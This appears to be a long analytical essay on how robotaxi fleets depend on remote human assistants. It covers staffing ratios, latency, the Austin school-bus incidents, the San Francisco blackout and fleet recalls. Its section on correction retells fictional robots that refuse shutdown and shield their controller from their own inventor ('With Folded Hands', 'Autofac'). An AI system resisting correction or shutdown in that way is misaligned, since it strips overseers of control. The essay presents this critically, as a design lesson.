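Based on the available numbers, Waymo has too few agents for people to be secretly driving its cars all day. About 70 agents on duty around the clock can work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars make more than 400,000 trips in that time. That leaves less than two minutes of agent time per trip, even if no agent is ever idle. Agents could still make frequent short interventions. Markey's letters cite a 2021 Reuters report in which an anonymous former Waymo operator recalled having to "disengage" the system around 30 times a day, while Waymo publicly reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The two figures may be based on different definitions, so any company that publishes a rate should also publish its definition.

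The companies offered some evidence in place of the missing figures. Waymo says the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its programme in 2025, spent several days at a remote-assistance site and confirmed that it followed the industry's best-practice document. However, Waymo's summary of the audit does not include a rate of wrong answers. For Aurora, Interiano describes a requirement that a truck should stay safe even if nobody responds to its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. That is a good principle and makes the speed of the response much less important, but it does not help when a prompt response is wrong.

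Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to investigate the industry's remote assistance. His office also promised a bill with standards for where remote staff work, what qualifications they need, how long signals may take and what companies must report.

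### How much a delay matters

A remote worker always sees events after a delay. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected the following one-way delays between vehicles and remote staff, in milliseconds. A dash marks a figure missing from the office's report.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
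| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 | – |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

These delays can be serious for a remote driver. A car at 30 miles per hour covers about 13 metres a second. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, it travels more than 3 metres before the picture reaches the driver and another 3 before the command gets back, not counting the driver's reaction time. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's 10-mile-per-hour limit, the car would move about 1.3 metres in that time, which is tolerable on an empty road but less so beside a pedestrian. Tesla, the company for which the delay matters most, did not provide a figure.

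An extra tenth of a second on the network matters little when remote staff are only giving advice, since Waymo says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If an answer takes five seconds, a car at 30 miles per hour will have travelled 67 metres, and a suggestion about a gap in the traffic will be useless however fast the connection. Advice works when the car has stopped or the question can wait. Markey's office is therefore less convincing when it argues that every millisecond counts for remote assistance in a sudden emergency, since the companies do not rely on remote assistants to prevent crashes. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for this kind of work.

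Waymo and the senator's office also disagree about the delay when staff work from the Philippines. Waymo argues that physical distance matters much less than the layout of the network, and points out that its American centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. The office replies that Waymo's own figures show a delay two-thirds longer from overseas. The office is right that distance matters, because light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 12,000-kilometre route adds at least 60 milliseconds. Waymo is still probably right that its cars can tolerate this delay, as long as the staff only advise.

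Several companies say their vehicles will pull over or stop if the connection is poor. The office treats this as an admission that the vehicles depend on remote staff, which is partly right. A car that stops safely when it cannot get an answer from remote staff does not need them to avoid a crash, but it may need them to finish the trip.

### The school buses in Austin

The best-documented failures of delegation in a robotaxi fleet involve school buses. Drivers in Texas must not pass a stopped school bus while it displays its stop signals, but Waymo's cars repeatedly did during the 2025–26 school year, for at least two reasons.

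The first was a software fault. As Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused no known trouble with stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behavior of other road users. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

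This is close to the weakness in Powell's reasoning about QT-1. The feature had behaved acceptably as long as another part of the software predicted correctly, so its earlier results were little guide to what it would do once those predictions changed. Waymo's overall record would not have exposed the fault either. The company told Markey that its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers over their first 127 million driverless miles, and passing a school bus without hitting anyone would not worsen that figure.

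Review after the event did find the fault. Field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, engineers identified the cause in October, and an update reached every affected car by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. By then the cars had received 12 citations. Waymo filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the update was sufficient, so it declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

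The second reason was that a person gave a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight, and the weather was clear.

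An empty Waymo car coming the other way on the undivided road was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. A vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, and nobody crashed.

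Every company told Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. Whether the software can reject bad advice depends largely on the type of question. When an agent suggests a path, the onboard software can check it against its own sensor data and refuse it if a cyclist is in the way. In Austin, the agent answered a factual question about the bus. The software could reject that answer only if it ranked its own reading of the bus above the agent's, and in that case it had little reason to request help. The NTSB has not yet determined why the car accepted the answer.

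A more cautious design would require a second agent to confirm a "No", because a wrong "No" may endanger a child. The software could still act on a single "Yes", since a wrong one would only make the car wait a minute. If each agent wrongly answered "No" once in 100 such cases, independently of the other, both would do so only once in 10,000. The improvement would be smaller if both agents had to work from the same poor image.

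Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had given the agent an out-of-date picture. Its investigation had found that Waymo's overseas staff, about half the total, need only a Philippine licence. But this agent was in Michigan, where a typical delay is 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so a normal delay cannot explain the agent's answer. The NTSB has not ruled out a faulty connection. The agent may also have misread the scene, had a poor view of the bus or pressed the wrong button.

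Markey had asked the companies about crashes and near-misses in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo declined to answer that question in February, citing confidentiality, two weeks before the NTSB published its account. Only Motional said plainly that it had had no such cases.

The November update could not have prevented the January mistake, because it corrected the car's priorities, not the agent's answer. More incidents followed, including one on 25 March that the NTSB is also investigating, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo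 Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, though a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

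Remote staff have been more useful after a collision. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit a child, who reported minor injuries. No remote worker could have braked in time, but the car needed a person to deal with the aftermath. The NTSB records that an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

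Asking people to watch the cars more closely, one possible response to the Austin case, tends to disappoint. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and step in when it fails. But even a motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators' skills also fade without practice, so they are rusty when they have to take over a process that is already behaving oddly.

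Better automation makes this worse. Suppose a worker approves one proposal from a vehicle every ten seconds, and one in 10,000 is bad. The worker will see a bad one about every 28 hours, or once in roughly four shifts. In between, the worker can approve everything without looking, which is quicker and gives the right answer every time.

Experiments with remote supervision also suggest that people are poorly suited to watching a quiet screen, even when the stakes are supposed to be high. In a 2013 study by Mary Cummings and colleagues, volunteers supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours with very little to do, and they were distracted for much of the session.

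Robotaxi companies avoid the worst version of this job by having vehicles send questions, so agents don't have to watch uneventful journeys. This is the best argument for Waymo's refusal to have people monitor its cars, but it means that agents start without context. Bainbridge noted that control-room operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a sense of what the plant was doing. A Waymo agent sees only a few seconds of one car's trip before moving on to another car.

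The companies also try to keep their staff alert. May Mobility gives them a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work and keeps their phones out of reach. Tesla uses software to detect inattention. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from the desk and a system for reporting fatigue. Waymo says its agents can easily log out for a rest because their interactions are short. It suspends an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, until the agent has retrained. These are sensible precautions, but none of the letters includes data on whether they reduce errors. Waymo also assesses its agents on both correctness and handling time, which can conflict when the safest response is to take more time, such as by looking at the bus again.

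Airport security partly makes up for the rarity of real threats by using software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. This gives screeners more practice and shows managers how many they miss. A fleet operator could likewise put old requests with known answers into the live queue, with no vehicle waiting for the response. Waymo already uses recordings of real events to train its agents, so it should have plenty of material.

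## How many robots one supervisor can handle

Even an alert and well-trained agent can supervise only so many machines at once. In Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), the robot Dave directs six other robots but can manage only five at once. Powell, who is field-testing Dave, blames his breakdowns on the "six-way order", which Dave has to give only in an emergency.

A fault like this can easily stay hidden. Suppose, for illustration, that each subsidiary needs close direction half the time. Dave then directs three of them on average, well within its limit, so a manager who looked only at its average workload would conclude that it had capacity to spare. If the subsidiaries needed direction at unrelated moments, all six would need it together only 0.5^6 of the time, or about 1.6%. If each needed it a tenth of the time, the figure would be one in a million. But a cave-in gives all six the same problem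 at the same moment, so these odds no longer apply.

### Neglect time and interaction time

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate fan-out, the number of robots one supervisor can handle, from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its supervisor turns to something else. Interaction time, which they call interaction effort, is how long the supervisor then needs to understand the robot's situation and get it going again.

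fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, its supervisor can help nine other robots during those nine minutes, so the fan-out is 10. The "+ 1" counts the robot getting help. An ordinary car needs its driver's attention almost constantly, so its neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is 1.

A smarter robot usually has a longer neglect time, but it may also take longer to instruct. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot whose orders must be written in formal logic. It might run unattended for a long time, but writing the orders could take so long that the supervisor would be worse off.

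### Racing robots through a maze

Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots in their 2004 paper *Fan-out*. Some of the paid students they first recruited didn't try very hard, so the researchers switched to races with cash prizes. In each race, eight people searched identical mazes on their own screens. Each person had ten targets to find and 18 robots, which was more than anyone could use. The simplest type of robot drove towards its goal until it hit an obstacle. The second type bounced off obstacles and kept trying, and the third planned a path around whatever its sensors could detect. The researchers measured the average number of robots active at a time.

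| Type of robot | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, nearly doubled for the best robots when the maze became easier, although neither the robots nor the controls had changed. A fan-out figure applies only to surroundings like those in which it was measured. If a city suddenly becomes harder to drive in, one person can supervise fewer cars.

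Olsen and Wood could not time the interactions directly, because most of the work goes on in the user's head. Instead, they calculated interaction time by dividing a robot's average active time by the fan-out. The result was about 3 for all three robot types, as expected if the formula was right, since the controls were the same. This is weaker evidence than a direct measurement, but clearly different results would have counted against the formula.

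At first the researchers measured neglect time by putting a robot in a random place and timing how long it ran before getting stuck. This led them to predict that one person could handle far more robots than was actually possible, because people stepped in early when they spotted a dead end ahead and often did not trust the robots to sort out small problems.

The formula can also be wrong for robots that need almost constant attention. When the simple robots ran at their highest speed, the measured fan-out was 0.89, even though neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 can never be less than 1. The "+ 1" counts the robot being helped as working, but that robot may stand still while its user decides what to do.

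Interaction time also rose as people kept more robots active. With the bouncing robots, it was about 2.5 at the highest speeds, when users could keep fewer than two active, and 3.5 at the lowest speed, when they could keep more than four active. Olsen and Wood suggest that users of many robots spend more time checking which one needs help and remembering what it was doing.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. The study found that the two most common models of fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, both gave figures that were too high. The robot's ability sets the upper limit, and the real number falls further below it as the supervisor's estimate gets worse. A self-driving car company that measures only how long its cars can manage alone will probably overestimate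 how many of them one person can supervise.

Fan-out can rise without the robots getting more done. Slowing the simple robots to a third of their top speed raised their fan-out from 0.89 to 2.54, because they took longer to run into things. But almost three times as many robots, each moving at a third of the speed, cover about the same ground. A robotaxi company could likewise raise its ratio of cars to staff by slowing the cars, without carrying more passengers.

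### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

The same arithmetic works for a pool of agents who share a fleet. Suppose that each of 3,000 cars requests help once an hour and that each answer takes an agent one minute (the request rate and answer time are invented). A car then runs for 59 minutes between one-minute interactions, so the fan-out is 59 ÷ 1 + 1 = 60. On average, 3,000 ÷ 60 = 50 agents are busy.

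A company with 70 agents on duty has a comfortable margin. If the cars run into trouble independently, the number of agents needed at any moment typically varies by about seven, the square root of 50, in either direction. All 70 would be busy less than 1% of the time. If a single agent looked after 60 cars, two requests in the same minute would start a queue, and the agent would have no free time to clear it. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated several operators sharing a group of robots, and their results suggest that operators may be more effective below full capacity.

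Now suppose each car starts asking for help twice an hour. The fan-out drops to 30 cars per agent, so the company needs 100 agents. Its 70 agents can give 4,200 answers an hour, but 6,000 requests arrive. After half an hour, 900 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait about 13 minutes.

These figures are an upper bound, because a car that is waiting for an answer does not send new requests. If the remaining cars send requests at random times, a better estimate after half an hour is about 580 waiting cars and a delay of eight minutes. The queue then grows more slowly and levels off at 900 cars, while the 70 agents, with a fan-out of 30, keep the other 70 × 30 = 2,100 cars going.

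| Requests per car per hour | Fan-out | Agents needed | Cars waiting once the queue levels off, with 70 agents | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 2 | 30 | 100 | 900 | 13 minutes |
| 3 | 20 | 150 | 1,600 | 23 minutes |
| 6 | 10 | 300 | 2,300 | 33 minutes |

Passengers would hardly notice a 30% rise in requests, because the agents would still have a little time to spare, but if requests doubled, almost a third of the fleet would be waiting. The company therefore can't tell much from months of good service about how close it is to its limit.

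Extra staff also help much less if they arrive late. If 30 more agents logged on after the queue had reached 900 cars, about 320 would still be waiting half an hour later. The same 30 agents could have prevented nearly all of the queue if they had been on duty from the start.

### How thinly Waymo spreads its agents

Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty and 3,000 cars for February 2026, or about 43 cars per agent. This ratio is not a fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle at once, because some cars are parked or charging at any given time, some agents are idle, and the 70 include the team that deals with crashes.

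The ratio does limit how much help the cars can get, though. Seventy agents can provide 4,200 minutes of attention an hour, or 1.4 minutes per car. If the average car needed more than that, the queue would grow. Waymo refuses to publish its request rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether its cars normally use a tenth of that time or nearly all of it.

The fleet has grown since then. Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) adds a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. In November the cars provided more than half a million rides a week (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). The February figure still appears to be the latest public count of agents.

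| Cars | Agents on duty at February's ratio | Cars per agent if the number of agents stayed at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 70 | 43 |
| 4,000 | 93 | 57 |
| 8,000 | 187 | 114 |
| 20,000 | 467 | 286 |

Waymo expects to need fewer agents than the middle column suggests. In its reply to Markey, it wrote that requests do not grow in proportion to miles, because software improvements have reduced requests per mile. This is plausible, and it is how a fleet operator ought to raise its fan-out, but it concerns the average number of requests. Waymo also wrote that it tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage to make sure it has enough staff. Such forecasts should work well for predictable demand, such as on a Friday evening, but they are less useful when the traffic lights go out.

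### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later at about 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is making the safest choice. Waymo adopted this precaution early on, and it had worked in smaller outages. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which Waymo published three days after the blackout, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. In it, Waymo also acknowledges that so many confirmation requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and that the delayed answers added to the congestion.

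Such a surge does not require many cars. In the invented fleet of 3,000, each car normally sends one request for help an hour. If 1,000 of them are caught in a blackout, and each meets a dark signal every two minutes and requests help at one in ten of them, each sends three extra requests an hour. The fleet's total then rises from 3,000 requests an hour to 6,000, although nothing has changed for the other 2,000 cars.

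Some Waymo cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle of the intersection. A Mission District resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his apartment, and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up.

Waymo paused the service that evening. It directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to traffic. Passengers could order rides again on Sunday afternoon.

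More details about the effects on emergency services emerged on 2 March 2026, when a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve stranded cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's first responders moved at least two of the cars.

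SFCTA also puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500, which is hard to reconcile with other figures. Fortune reported at the time that Waymo operated "hundreds" of robotaxis in San Francisco. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* puts Waymo's fleet across all cities at just over 2,500, so 1,500 would be more than half. The 1,500 figure may count stops, with some cars stalling several times. Either way, there were far more stalls than 70 agents could have handled at once, if Waymo had about as many on duty in December as in February.

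The surge also delayed answers on the hotline that police and firefighters use to reach Waymo, and in one case the company took almost an hour to respond. If a towing crew needs an hour to retrieve each car, again an invented figure, ten crews need more than six hours to retrieve 63 cars. In the hour a crew spends on one car, a remote agent could answer 60 one-minute questions, so it matters a great deal whether the agent answers before the car needs towing.

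### Whether Waymo should have been ready

The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called what happened during the blackout an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not cope with so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Smart Cities Dive reported that he called the failure "entirely foreseeable" on LinkedIn.

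Koopman's argument is more convincing than Waymo's appeal to the exceptional scale of the outage, even though the city had advised residents to stay at home. Waymo already knew from smaller outages that its cars asked for confirmation at dark signals, so it could have estimated how many requests a larger outage would produce. Waymo said it was refining the confirmation rule to match its current scale, which amounts to admitting that it had kept a rule from its early days while the fleet grew.

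Koopman's distinction between software and management is less convincing. The cars sent the requests because Waymo had programmed them to, and Waymo's main remedy was a software update. A rule that is sensible for 100 cars can overwhelm the staff when thousands of cars follow it, even if every car behaves as intended.

An earlier suspension would probably have helped, since much of a backlog can form within half an hour and the service ran for several hours after the blackout began. But the blackout also disrupted some of the city's trains, so some passengers who had already lost their train would have lost the cars too. A suspension also does not clear the streets by itself, because the cars still have to drive through the same dark junctions to park.

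Koopman was most worried about an earthquake. He and Missy Cummings, who runs a robotics centre at George Mason University and has advised the federal road safety regulator, told Insurance Journal that companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size, and should have to show they can handle large-scale failures to get them. Cummings also wants the federal government to ensure that companies have backup remote operations. Matthew Wansley, a law professor quoted by Smart Cities Dive, wants regulators to require companies to take part in simulated emergencies.

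Simulations look particularly useful here because a company's everyday figures contain little information about a surge. A regulator could ask Waymo to send its agents six times the usual number of requests on a quiet night, with no real cars waiting for the answers, and measure how long the queue became. Backup staff would help in another blackout if they could start within minutes, but they would be of little use after an earthquake that also brought down the phone network.

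### Cars that block one another

The fan-out formula counts a waiting robot only as idle. In a simulated maze, waiting delays only that robot's own work, but a car waiting in a junction also stops other cars, including some from its own fleet.

Bryant Walker Smith observed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that pictures of the blackout showed some robotaxis blocking others, so freeing one might require moving another first. He argued that this may be difficult if Waymo's system treats each car as independent.

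Suppose nine Waymo cars are stuck behind a tenth that has stopped in a junction, and the tenth was the last to ask for help. If agents take requests in the order they arrive, at one minute each, they spend nine minutes answering cars that cannot move. Some of those answers will be out of date by the time the junction clears, so the cars may have to ask again. If an agent answers the tenth car first, the whole line can start moving after one minute.

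Repeated requests make the shortage worse. If every car had to send two requests before it could move, the agents would spend two minutes on each problem, and the fan-out would fall by about half. Smith warned that sorting and assigning requests poorly could create "spiraling delays" beyond those that a lack of staff would cause. He was speculating about Waymo, and also considered that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or been rejecting the agents' advice. Of these explanations, his warning about delays best fits Waymo's account of a backlog, which appeared soon afterwards. Waymo did not say in that account how it ordered the requests or how many agents were on duty.

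Crandall and Cummings (2007) explicitly assume that the robots in a team perform independent tasks. That is reasonable for a few robots searching separate rooms, and for robotaxis on most days, when a car stuck behind a delivery van in one district has no effect on a car in another. The assumption fails in a blackout, because the cars need help for the same reason and then get in one another's way.

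Smith also questions whether a car that stops in a lane to wait should be classified as Level 4. A Level 4 car is supposed to keep driving safely or reach a minimal risk condition without human help. If it pauses in traffic in a way that a human driver would not, he argues, Level 3 may be more accurate. He has been pushing for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Such a standard would make unanswered requests much less harmful, because 900 cars waiting at the kerb would disrupt a city much less than 900 waiting in its junctions.

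### What Waymo changed

Waymo's first response was to give its cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the formula, this lengthens neglect time. If the cars in the invented blackout sent a request at one dark signal in 30 instead of one in ten, the fleet would send 4,000 requests an hour, which 70 agents could just handle.

The change removes some human checks, however. Whether that makes the crossings less safe depends partly on how often an agent's answer used to change what the car did, a figure Waymo would not give Markey. Agents can also be wrong, as the school bus case in Austin showed, so a slow confirmation from an overworked agent may not have been much of a safeguard.

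At the March hearing, Waymo apologized for the disruption and said it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a form of triage to decide which problems to handle first. Triage does not increase the number of answers per hour, but it can put a car blocking an ambulance ahead of one waiting beside a park. It should also help when cars block one another, if the system can identify which has to move first.

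Waymo agreed with city officials that it relied too much on first responders to move its cars. But it declined to tell city supervisors how long its stalled cars had obstructed traffic, what its ratio of remote staff to cars was, or when it would be able to respond faster. Withholding the ratio was odd, since Waymo had published its worldwide numbers of agents and cars two weeks earlier. The other two answers matter more, because without them the city cannot judge whether the changes would be enough if an outage of the same size hit a larger fleet.

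### Powell's cure

Asimov was right about what overloads a supervisor. Dave's subsidiaries and Waymo's cars needed little attention most of the time, but when one event affected a whole fleet, all its robots needed attention at once. Asimov was also right that a controller with this weakness can pass every test on an ordinary day.

A fleet's collapse is usually less complete than Dave's, though. In the example with doubled requests, 2,100 of the 3,000 cars keep running.

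Powell's solution would not work as well for the invented fleet. He shoots one robot, which cuts the load by a sixth, and that is enough because Dave can handle five. Removing one car from the fleet would make no noticeable difference. The company would have to take 900 cars off the road, preferably before they stopped. Once a car has stalled in a junction, removing it from the agents' queue still leaves it in the way until a tow crew arrives. Powell avoids this problem because the robot he shoots does not block the tunnel.

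Reducing the number of active machines can still be sensible if the operator does it early and on a large enough scale, as Zoox says it is prepared to do and Waymo eventually did. But the operator then loses the work those machines were doing. A mining company that bought six subsidiaries would not be satisfied with Dave controlling only five, even if he did so perfectly.

Powell and Donovan's plan to permanently repair the circuit that a six-way order strains is a better model. Waymo's update is similar, since it keeps the fleet at full size and deals with the particular requests that caused the overload. This approach works only for emergencies that the engineers have thought of. A car updated to handle power cuts may still need human guidance in a flood.

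## Course correction: stopping, restricting and updating a fleet

Powell can shoot one of Dave's subsidiaries, and Waymo can rewrite the rule that swamped its agents with requests. These corrections work only if the right people hear about the problem and are allowed to change the controller. In each of two classic stories, one of these conditions is missing.

### A factory that accepts only complaints

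In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), a network of automated factories built to supply people during a war keeps running after the war ends. Its driverless trucks bring the survivors food and household goods, and nobody can cancel the deliveries. The factories also use up the raw materials that people would need to make things themselves.

The network accepts customer reports of defective products, so a group of survivors complains that the milk is "pizzled", a word they made up. The factory cannot match this to any known defect and sends a talking machine to investigate. The machine can discuss milk, but the survivors cannot get it to accept their demand that the factory shut down. They eventually trick two factories into fighting over scarce tungsten. The war ruins the local factory, but deep underground it soon starts launching capsules that will grow into new factories.

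The factory has no feedback channel for telling it to stop. Customers can only report that a product is faulty, and the factory responds only by making a better one.

Robotaxis can have a milder version of this problem. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco with a rolling roadblock when a Waymo car tried to get past. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked that too, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Footage described in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. The car evidently didn't recognize the roadblock, as human drivers usually would, and the officers had no quicker way to signal it to stay back.

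### An inventor who locks himself out

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), humanoid robots follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They guard people so thoroughly that they take over driving, cooking and anything else that might hurt someone. One central relay on a distant planet controls all the humanoids. Their inventor, Sledge, designed it so that nobody could tamper with it, because he feared what people would do with the robots if they could.

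When Sledge realizes his mistake, the protection stops him too. He builds a weapon to destroy the relay from Earth, but the humanoids have already shielded it. They then operate on his brain, and he wakes up content, believing he only imagined inventing them.

The humanoids hear objections, but they treat an objection as a form of unhappiness and cure it, so better feedback would not help. Sledge instead needed permission to change the controller, but he had designed the system without it.

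He had a decent reason for the lock, because a fleet that any stranger can reprogram is dangerous. But he could have kept strangers out without also excluding everyone responsible for the robots. Waymo, for example, controls its own software but cannot stop California from changing its permit.

### Four kinds of correction

| Correction | Example | Typical speed | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
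| Stop one machine | A robotaxi halts after a collision | Seconds | The machine may have stopped in a bad place |
| Restrict the fleet | Waymo keeps its cars off freeways | Minutes to days | The software still has the fault |
| Replace the software | Waymo changes how its cars respond to roadworks | Days to months | The update may fail or add a new fault |
| Withdraw the fleet | Waymo pauses its service during a flood | Hours | People lose the service, and the cars still have to get home |

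Most serious problems call for more than one of the three measures: stopping, restricting and updating the fleet. A restriction can be as simple as a new boundary on a map, so it is quick to apply and easy to undo. But if the company lifts it without fixing the software, the cars can make the same mistake again.

### Why stopping is not always safe

Unlike a warehouse robot, a delivery drone cannot stop wherever it is, and stopping on a railway crossing puts a car in more danger. Even an ordinary junction can be a bad place to stop, as incidents showed in San Francisco during the blackout and in Wuhan when robotaxis stopped in traffic.

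The term "minimal risk condition" can make a stopped car sound safer than it is. Stopping is an adequate response to a broken sensor, but the term gives little guidance on what a car should do after hitting a person.

This gap mattered in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a driverless car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why, and Cruise published the review in January 2024. It gives this sequence:

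1. At about 9:30 p.m., the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan in the next lane moved off from a green light. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal.
2. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.
3. The Cruise car had barely begun to brake when it struck her and ran over her. It then stopped.
4. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. For that kind of crash, Cruise had programmed the car to pull over out of traffic.
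5. The car set off again with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7.7 miles per hour.
6. One of its rear wheels was turning differently from the others because of her body. The software took this for a mechanical fault and stopped the car for good.

The woman was seriously injured but survived. A camera on the car's side had a view of her legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

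The car had therefore already stopped, and then moved again to find a better place to stop. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car, because a car standing in a traffic lane may be hit again, and a rule that kept every car in place after every bump would block many streets. But staying put unnecessarily usually causes only a traffic jam, while pulling over with someone underneath the car can kill them. The car should therefore move only when the software has good evidence that nobody is there, and a guess about which side was hit is too weak for that.

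The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November, it recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a crash. The DMV said that Cruise had not at first disclosed that one of its cars dragged a pedestrian after a crash, and that it learned this from another agency. Cruise disputed this account. The dispute mattered because regulators need to know about a problem before they can correct it. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

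### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Cruise's software update came too late to save the company. Waymo has had more chances. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Since then, it has had to correct the same kind of mistake three times.

The spring dates below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the federal filing in which Waymo explained its first freeway recall. The autumn dates come from Rivers and from Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

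| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, six times in all | Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how its cars dealt with closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, then sent new software to 3,871 cars between 16 and 29 June |
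| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed freeway lanes eight times | Waymo sent an update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones | California banned driverless Waymo cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles on 19 November |

In the filing, Waymo gave two possible causes for the spring incidents. The software sometimes failed to recognize roadworks. At other times it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, so a car might use a closed lane to get around something in its own lane. These faults need different fixes, because better recognition won't help a car that has detected the cones but gives priority to avoiding another hazard. Waymo's school-bus fault was a similar priority problem.

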